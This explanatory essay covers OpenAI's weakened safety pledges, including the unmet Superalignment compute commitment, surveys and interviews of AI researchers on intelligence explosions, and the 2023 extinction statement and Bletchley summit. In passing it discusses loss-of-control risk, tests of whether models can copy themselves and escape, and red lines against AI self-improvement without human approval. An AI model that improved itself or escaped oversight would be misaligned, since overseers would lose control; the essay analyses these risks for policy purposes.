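OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the company's charter clause on assisting other developers instead of racing them, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as evidence that the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. The cap was meant to remove the incentive to risk a catastrophic release in pursuit of unlimited profit. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025.

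The Charter's clause about stepping aside for a safer rival has lasted longer, at least on paper. It was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, although *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) leaves it out and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further. He does not specify what would begin such a period, whereas the Charter suggested a numerical threshold for applying the clause.

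The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings loosened in a similar way. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found that the 2024 filing cut the statement to one sentence, which says that AGI should benefit all of humanity and doesn't mention safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the removal of "safely" with the company's restructuring. The wording of a tax form is weak evidence of what engineers do. How an AI company allocates computing power is better evidence, because every team wants more of it.

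### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and make it trustworthy, then rely on it to solve the rest of the problem using vast amounts of computing power.

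OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The pledge referred to computing power secured by July 2023, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company bought more chips.

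In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Kahn interviewed six people familiar with the team's work for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), and all six said the team had never received close to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. The team did publish research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back more ambitious ideas.

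One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. The source's three readings look like this if OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023:

| Reading of the pledge | Units in each of the first three years | Units in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1 or 2 | 17 or 14 |

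Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later investigated Altman for the New Yorker, and they discuss their article with Kate Klonick in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). They found that the team had received 1 to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If that percentage refers to the July 2023 stock, OpenAI broke the pledge under the first two readings and was on schedule under the third. If it refers to a later, larger total, the team received somewhat more than the table suggests. Even under the most generous reading, OpenAI would have to deliver most of the computing power by July 2027, long after it disbanded the team that was supposed to use it.

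OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Its best defence is that, in the original announcement, it dedicated the computing power to the problem and expected "many teams" to contribute. Altman used a looser version that summer, posting that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. Those efforts could include filtering ChatGPT's answers, which has little to do with controlling a superintelligence. Without a published breakdown, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept either version of the promise.

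Explaining his departure publicly, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OODA Loop reports that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time. Goldman (2024) quotes his parting advice to OpenAI's employees: "Learn to feel the AGI." He evidently thought that his colleagues would behave more cautiously if they took the prospect of AGI more seriously. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

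Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was developing over theories about how to control future ones. That position is respectable, and some researchers would prefer it, but it differed from what OpenAI had announced the previous July.

### From licences to a light touch

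In testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Altman proposed an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and withdraw licences from developers that broke its safety rules. He also favoured independent audits, and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023) reports that he called regulation urgent. The proposal closely resembled the one in his 2015 post.

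Within a week, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect work on superintelligence. They did not propose stopping that work. They thought a halt would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail, so they concluded that "we have to get it right".

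Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on how the United States could win the AI race that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be disastrous for American leadership. The kind of licensing agency he had wanted in 2023 would have had the power to withhold such approval. He now asked for a single, light-touch federal framework. His main argument was the risk of losing the lead to another country, a worry he had dismissed in 2015. OpenAI had already opposed a California safety bill the previous summer.

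The change is hard to explain by a loss of belief. In June 2025, a month after the hearing, Altman wrote in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" that "the takeoff has started". Scientists were already using AI to speed up AI research, which he called a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. He still wanted researchers to solve the alignment problem, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. But he expected people to adapt to each advance as it came, and proposed no new regulator. He had moved towards the gradual scenario that he had mentioned only in passing in 2015.

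### Why the promises weakened

Altman could have changed his mind about the risk for good reasons. In *Our principles* he calls OpenAI's past nervousness about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, "a misplaced worry". He says the company learned from that episode to release systems step by step so that society could adjust. Someone who drew that lesson would prefer testing real models to theorising about future ones, and might come to see licensing as premature. But the lesson explains much less well why OpenAI pledged 20% in July 2023 and then turned down requests for a fraction of it, since GPT-2 had been out for years by then.

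Competition fits more of the record. The founders worried about Google from the beginning, and in early 2018 Musk told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure" against it. By 2025 OpenAI also had strong American and Chinese rivals. But belief still matters as an explanation, because people who expect the first AGI to confer enormous power have more reason to fear coming second. Altman, quoted by Euronews, has written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". Belief in an intelligence explosion could have both inspired the promises and made them too hard to keep.

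Revenue, as a motive, is just as hard to separate from belief. In 2017 the founders wanted investors because they thought general AI would require expensive hardware. Once ChatGPT had millions of users, chips used for safety research could not serve customers or train the next product. Leike wrote to the board that OpenAI was putting product and revenue "above all else", according to an anonymous summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*. Five of Kahn's sources said the safety team's shortage of chips grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and lost his influence in the company, which would make office politics part of the explanation. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start, which would mean OpenAI's leaders never gave the pledge much priority.

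The emails count against the idea that the founders invented their fears for publicity, because they expressed much the same fears in private. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* also judges Altman sincere, having compared his 2015 posts with OpenAI's later principles. But being sincere about the danger is compatible with making a particular promise carelessly, or without meaning to keep it. The founders' emails in the archive predate the 2023 pledge of computing power, so they reveal nothing about what Altman intended by it. His testimony is no easier to read. A licensing system in 2023 would have burdened newcomers more than the market leader, and approval rules in 2025 would have slowed OpenAI's own releases, so self-interest could account for both positions. (OpenAI returned to calling for mandatory national rules in 2026.)

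Fortune (2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims at trial because he filed them too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) adds that the jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form. OpenAI has not published its quarterly compute budgets for 2023 and 2024, which would show how much compute the Superalignment team requested, how much it received and which projects had priority.

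There is no sign that the Superalignment team took resources from work on present harms, or that this work gained from the team's losses. OpenAI had presented Superalignment as an addition to its work on bias, disinformation and misuse, and Leike complained of losing out to products. In this case, both kinds of safety work competed for chips and staff with OpenAI's commercial business.

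## What AI researchers say they believe

OpenAI's founders wrote about superintelligence in blog posts and emails, but those writings don't show how common their beliefs are among AI researchers. Surveys and interviews suggest that most researchers think an intelligence explosion is possible, but far fewer expect one soon after human-level AI. Belief seems to be strongest inside the frontier developers.

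### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It received responses from 352 people in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions, so only about 300 people answered each question about an intelligence explosion in 2023.

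*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the first three surveys. The questions about an explosion ask what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One question presents an argument much like Good's. According to this argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technology in general and AI in particular, and this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. The survey then asks respondents, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

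Another question asks how likely it is that technological progress worldwide will speed up dramatically within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence, and within 30 years. The remaining question uses the same two periods and asks how likely it is that AI will become vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answers were:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument for an explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
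| Explosive progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being right, but thought explosive progress within two years fairly unlikely. The wording explains part of the difference. The argument is only that the loop *could* make progress ten times faster, and within five years rather than two, so a researcher can accept it and still expect something slower. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect a rapid acceleration but considered it a substantial possibility. Even a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years would be a reason to prepare early, since the European Union took about three years to pass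 its AI Act.

These medians hardly moved between 2016 and 2023, though they could hide some change, because respondents rated the argument in wide bands and people tend to give round numbers for probabilities. Researchers did, however, come to expect human-level AI sooner. In 2022 their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060. A year later, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date was 2047. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had reported a similar median, 2040 to 2050, from an earlier poll of experts.

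The 2023 respondents were much more cautious than the companies about automated AI research. They gave a 50% chance that within about 19 years, or by around 2042, AI would be able to carry out a machine learning study and write it up to the standard of a leading conference. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher about 14 years before that.

These dates depend heavily on how the survey asks for them. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave even odds that all tasks could be automated by 2047, but when asked about all occupations, they gave even odds by 2116. The survey also found that people asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was by certain years put it 34 years away, while those asked when it would reach certain probabilities put it 17 years away. How the forecasts change over time is therefore better evidence than any particular date.

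Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that few people dropped out after seeing the questions. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample, although those who had thought about them a lot gave a median of 9%. This is a good defence of the extinction figure, but it doesn't show that the answers about an intelligence explosion were equally free of bias. Open Philanthropy, which had also supported MIRI, funded the survey. AI Impacts says much of the money went on paying respondents, to reduce bias.

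AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the project's fourth survey, which was run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved earlier again, to 2042. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment doubled to 10%. Portfolio's report does not cover the questions about an intelligence explosion. The survey's response rate had fallen to 10%, and the answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

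The fourth survey probably underrepresents researchers at frontier developers, because those companies publish less and less in the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. The largest surveys are therefore least informative about the people trying to automate AI research.

A newer survey is too small to fill the gap. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 published researchers in early October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. About 26% thought recursive self-improvement already existed, another 21% expected it within two years, and only 3% thought it would never happen. Cybernews described recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself and being able to continue with reduced human intervention, so some respondents may have been thinking of today's coding assistants and others of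 a process that needs almost no human involvement.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Earlier interview projects were smaller and concentrated on bottlenecks and forecasts. Owen of Epoch AI spoke to eight researchers, and Leibowich, Jurkovic and Forethought's Tom Davidson spoke to five.

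Of the 25 researchers, 20 identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mainly because they thought it would make other dangers arrive sooner. Eighteen described it as amplifying all other AI risks, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Researchers could have these concerns without expecting runaway growth. Someone who expects AI to double the speed of research for a few years, and then level off, could still worry that regulators would fall behind.

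The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues recruited seven participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement and eight through workshops on related subjects. The other ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. The interviewers also raised the topic themselves, by asking every participant how automated AI research compared with other AI risks.

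The analysis also has weaknesses. Field alone devised the categories and applied them to the transcripts, so nobody can tell whether a second reader would have categorized them the same way. For the charts that group participants by opinion, the team used Claude to classify each transcript, although the participants included researchers from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study is more useful for the reasons participants gave than for its counts.

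Seventeen participants described a similar path to automated research, in which AI gets very good at programming, then takes over parts of research projects, and finally runs whole projects without people. They disagreed about whether the last step would come easily. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student thought current language models could not produce ideas that would change the field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance. Yet the same student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within a year or two, which shows that people can doubt an explosion and still have high expectations of AI research tools.

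Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But in 16 interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, and 11 participants mentioned limits on computing power.

According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use. The figure in the results section is lower. Of the 20 participants who took a clear position on what companies would do, 10 expected them to keep the systems internal, 4 expected public release, and 6 thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances.

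People who expected companies to keep their models secret argued that selling access would help competitors and use up scarce chips. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries. People who expected companies to release their models pointed to the need for revenue. A startup founder said the companies must raise another $20 billion every year and investors want to see growth. If companies do keep their models secret, a law that applies only when a company releases a model would miss the systems most likely to speed up AI research.

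### The divide between companies and universities

Most researchers at the frontier developers saw a clear path to automated AI research. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would require new ideas to overcome. Everyone interviewed at a frontier developer said that people at work regularly discussed recursive improvement. One said that leaders raised the dangers themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all.

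Participants gave several explanations for this difference. Company researchers see new systems early, and a former company researcher said that people inside the companies remembered past arguments about what AI could not do, which had "just turned out to be false". But people who already believe in an intelligence explosion may be more likely to join these companies, and the companies have a reason to encourage expectations that appeal to investors. Academics have incentives to be sceptical, because their field has a long history of broken promises and reviewers reward criticism. One PhD student said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics also feared losing funding.

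If company researchers believe in an explosion because they have seen better evidence, governments should give their forecasts extra weight. If the companies simply attract believers, agreement among their staff is much weaker evidence. Former employees once had the same access but no longer work for the companies, so their views help a little in testing these explanations. The four in the study had mixed views about how clear the path was. This is slight evidence that direct experience isn't the whole explanation, although some may have left because they had doubts, and what they had seen might have been out of date.

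Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Since much of that work is building AI, many of them evidently expect something close to automated AI research within about four years.

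The survey somewhat supports the explanation from experience. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of other Americans said it cut the time for at least one task to a quarter or less. However, Anthropic conducted the survey itself, its staff may have more tasks that suit AI, and people who believe in a technology may overestimate how much time it saves them.

The divide may be between a few frontier developers and everyone else, rather than between industry and academia. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers in industry and academia gave the same median risk of human extinction and had similar views on whether human-level AI would be good or bad. In the interviews, industry participants who worked outside the frontier developers tended to see major obstacles to automated research.

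Belief in an intelligence explosion may also differ between countries. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese companies were "very application oriented" and wanted to use AI to make money, and that people he spoke to online did not think an intelligence explosion was possible. Participants familiar with Germany and Britain reported similar scepticism there. If Chinese developers are not trying to set off an intelligence explosion, the argument that American companies must hurry because they are in a race is weaker. But a few interviews are weak evidence about a whole country, and AI Impacts found in 2023 that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

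### Red lines and transparency

Field and colleagues asked participants about red lines, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. One red line, proposed at a meeting of scientists in Beijing, is that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Participants were split over whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them.

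It is hard to decide where to draw a red line. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure. A benchmark score is easy to measure, but a system might reach the score without being dangerous, or become dangerous without reaching it. A company researcher thought it would be a "nightmare" to verify that developers were complying, and others feared that enforcement would require unacceptable surveillance. Timing was another worry, since a limit could come too early and block useful research, or too late to achieve anything. A former company researcher defended red lines for their simplicity, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

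Transparency had much wider support. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured it, although in the results section only five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. Both can be true, since a participant can want transparency and fixed limits. The most common proposals would require companies to report how far they had automated AI research, give outsiders more information about models used internally, and keep people meaningfully in charge.

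Company researchers have an interest in preferring reporting to limits that could stop their own work. But two nonprofit researchers also criticised red lines, and one of them wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring instead. Transparency would be useful whether or not an explosion is coming, because it would show governments whether research was accelerating. It would not by itself slow that research down.

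### Present and future risks

Researchers who take extinction seriously still worry more about other things. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. There is little sign that concern about extinction displaced concern about other risks. From 2023 to 2024, the median estimate of extinction risk doubled, while the share worried about false information fell only from 86% to 83%.

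In *Visions, Values, Voices*, a University College London-led survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, criticises the UCL survey's 4% response rate and its method of choosing whom to invite. Those criticisms are fair, but the two surveys' results don't conflict. A researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad and still name disinformation as their single main concern.

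Experts who rated risks one by one also did not divide neatly into those concerned about present risks and those concerned about future ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The five risks they expected to cause the most severe harm within five years were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, and false information. They assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

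Researchers agreed about the risks but not about how fast AI should develop. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic if progress sped up over the next five years, 34% if it slowed down, and 29% if it continued at the same pace. The share favouring "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9% in a year.

Support for more AI safety research was far higher, at 72%. The 2023 survey had tested whether support depended on how safety research was defined. Some respondents saw a definition whose examples included research on long-term existential risks, and others saw the same definition plus work on reducing bias in AI models. The addition made no significant difference to how much respondents wanted society to prioritise the research.

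## The extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit, 2023

By the start of 2023, belief in superintelligence had spread from mailing lists to AI companies and university departments, but it had barely affected what governments did. Two open letters that spring and an international summit in November changed this. Each time, critics objected that talk of superintelligence was taking attention from the harm that AI already did. Governments published a good deal about the summit and the institutions that followed, so readers can compare the objection with what officials did next.

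### The two letters

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The institute advertised the support of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 31,000 people signed, including Musk, but no leading laboratory paused.

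The letter covered both present and future dangers. Its signatories asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, take people's jobs, and "eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They wanted audits, watermarks on AI-generated content, liability for harm and a new regulator, all of which could apply to AI already in use. One footnote cited both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues criticised large language models for their biases and environmental harm.

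On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the next letter, a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared that concern. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed as heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. So did Sutskever, Legg, a member of the US Congress, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research had helped make modern AI possible. The center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed.

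Altman and Hassabis could sign the short statement without agreeing to pause anything, because it contained no policy. It also did not explain how AI might cause extinction, and neither letter mentioned AI systems that build better AI systems. Politicians therefore first encountered the belief mainly as a fear about where AI might lead, without Good's feedback loop.

Within two weeks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed steps towards global governance of AI and presented them as an answer to the experts' warning, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025). Fisher and Severini object that he treated the signatories' view as that of experts in general, although experts disagreed about whether AI would transform society at all. Others doubted the signatories' motives. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from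 technology* (2023) whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

### How the British government narrowed its summit

A few days before the Bletchley Park summit, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, explained why he was holding it. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, listed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse before turning to "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which people lose control of a "super intelligence". He quoted the extinction statement, then said nobody needed to lose sleep over that risk now. He thought leaders still had to act because so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of it.

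Sunak's speech is good evidence that the statement influenced a government, though the statement was not his only source. He had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before its release.

The summit was scheduled for 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had broken codes. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for participants, limited the summit to two main categories of frontier AI risk: misuse, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies and national policies, to avoid duplicating existing work.

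That division of labour depended on the other bodies covering their share of the issues. At home, the government relied on a white paper that gave regulators principles to apply but no new powers. Abroad, it pointed to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and a process run by the G7 group of rich countries. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine countries at Bletchley, including Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership. These countries could discuss loss of control with other governments at the summit, but they were not members of three of the forums to which Britain had referred the discussion of bias.

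Critics also objected to the term "frontier AI", which officials defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. He was partly right. The definition covered the best models of 2023, but each would drop out as better ones appeared, even if millions of people still used it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre objected more broadly that the term excluded the task-specific AI that organisations were already buying and using, even though it raised most of the same problems.

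Critics also objected to the guest list. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals, brought together by the Trades Union Congress and two campaign groups, told Sunak in a letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities whom AI affected most, such as people who lose a job or a loan because of an algorithm. *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023), a guest article in UKTN, later defended the summit's narrow focus, arguing that when Altman and Hinton warn of danger, others should take them at their word.

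### The premises of the distraction claim

The letter to Sunak was one version of what critics had been saying since March, and the calls to slow AI development in 2026 revived the dispute. Set out in full, the distraction claim has four premises:

1. Governments, journalists and the public have limited attention to give to AI.
2. Talk of superintelligence and extinction draws a large share of it.
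3. Work on present harms gets less attention as a result.
4. AI developers gain from the shift.

Sunak and Guterres both cited the extinction statement, so it clearly drew leaders' attention. It is harder to show that present harms received less attention as a result, because that requires knowing what governments would have done without the warnings. A panel at the Royal Society the day before Sunak's speech argued that the emphasis on existential risk had already taken focus from real-world harms, according to Computer Weekly. Attention was certainly scarce at Bletchley, which lasted two days and was originally planned for about 100 people, but it is less scarce across a government, which can hire new staff for a new problem. Later experiments have tested whether such warnings distract readers from present harms, but governments can behave differently.

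Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors replied to the pause letter on 31 March. They objected that the letter cited their paper to support a claim about "human-competitive intelligence" that the paper did not make. They argued that harm from AI came from choices companies were making now, including exploiting workers, taking data without consent and concentrating power in a few hands. In their view, calling AI a powerful digital mind hid who was responsible. They still supported some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks, and disagreed with it more about who was to blame for the harm than about which rules to pass.

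The *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", published on 27 June, focused on how developers benefit. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to own it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation, and that it lets executives and technologists dominate the debate. On this argument, talk of doomsday encourages a race as well as distracting from present risks, since a government that believes a superintelligence is coming may try to control it but may also try to build it first.

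The investor Marc Andreessen feared too much regulation, rather than too little as the editors of *Nature* did. Fisher and Severini report that he thought executives who warned of extinction wanted regulation because it would create a cartel that new companies could not enter. Both concerns could be right, since a developer might hope for light rules on its current products and heavy ones on its future rivals. But we can't infer much from motives about whether present harms lost attention. Developers could profit from warnings that did not hinder work on present harms, and sincere warnings could still crowd that work out.

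Gebru and Émile Torres made a more fundamental criticism in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the wish to build general AI to these movements, whose ideals they trace partly to eugenics. In their view, people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction share a project, and both encourage companies to build systems with no defined purpose. They argue that nobody can test such systems properly, so engineers should build AI for specific tasks instead.

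DeepMind's early years confirm part of this history. But an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true, and Bengio and Hinton became concerned after long careers in mainstream computer science. The argument about testing is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's ideology. It would also support many of the limits that people worried about extinction want.

### Whether the two agendas can share tools

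Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge had answered an earlier form of the claim in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), which argued against dividing the field into two camps. Research that makes today's systems more reliable and easier to explain can also help with more powerful ones, and the rules and institutions that governments create for present problems will shape how they handle later ones. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, added that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several separate questions, such as how capable a system is, how certain its effects are and how extreme they might be, and that two people in opposite camps may agree on most of these.

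Some campaigners tried to put this into practice. A week before the summit, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter asking for three American policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. British officials came close to the same view in *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, which described discrimination by a model as a kind of alignment problem because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

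The argument for shared tools is strongest when the same inspectors can test the same model for different harms. A public body with access to a new chatbot can test it for racial bias and for help with biological weapons. The argument is much weaker for the examples in the letter to Sunak. A bank's lending software may be simple and years old, so testing frontier models won't reveal its faults. Even a body equipped to test both has to decide how many staff to put on each.

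### What governments agreed and paid for

The summit covered more than its introduction had suggested. Societal harms, including bias and job losses, were one of the three main categories of risk in the discussion paper, which also recorded the objection that a focus on loss of control distracts from present harms. The fourth roundtable on risk dealt with AI's effects on society. Its participants applied the language of extinction to the present, concluding that AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", according to the chairs' notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Participants in the roundtable on loss of control were more cautious. They found no existential risk from current models and too little evidence to rule one out from later models, and thought a pause in some frontier development might be suitable.

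Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In one paragraph, they called human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and related matters all "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of addressing them. But the agenda they set covered only frontier risks. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and develop policies such as safety testing. Their strongest warning was of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they did not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction".

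The summit's practical results also concerned frontier oversight. Bengio was to lead an international scientific report, and several governments and companies agreed that states would test new models before release. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records participants' wish to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency, but for most of these harms it cites only work being done elsewhere. Judged by share of the agenda, the critics were right. But there is no sign that the summit replaced a planned meeting about discrimination, and the companies' promises were voluntary.

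Britain turned its £100 million Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The minister responsible, Michelle Donelan, quoted I. J. Good in her foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023): "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The institute planned to evaluate models in four areas: dangerous capabilities, societal impacts (including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination), security, and loss of control. Under loss of control, officials proposed to track whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones, a feedback loop that neither open letter had mentioned and that might bring rapid advances.

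The institute had no power to stop a release, and the government said the institute was not a regulator. Sunak had said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", partly because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Developers had agreed to scrutiny but left Bletchley with no new legal duties, much as the distraction claim would predict. But Sunak also described his presumption in favour of innovation as a point of principle, so he might have been just as reluctant to pass new laws on present harms.

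The funding figures do not show that money was moved away from work on discrimination. According to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), the taskforce's other main jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities, stayed with the ministry. The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, puts its funding at £66 million a year. In May 2024 the government offered up to £8.5 million in grants for research on AI's effects on society, which its announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, presented as a broadening of the institute's remit. The grants equal about 13% of the institute's current annual budget, so concern about frontier models had brought in some money for work on other harms, but not much.

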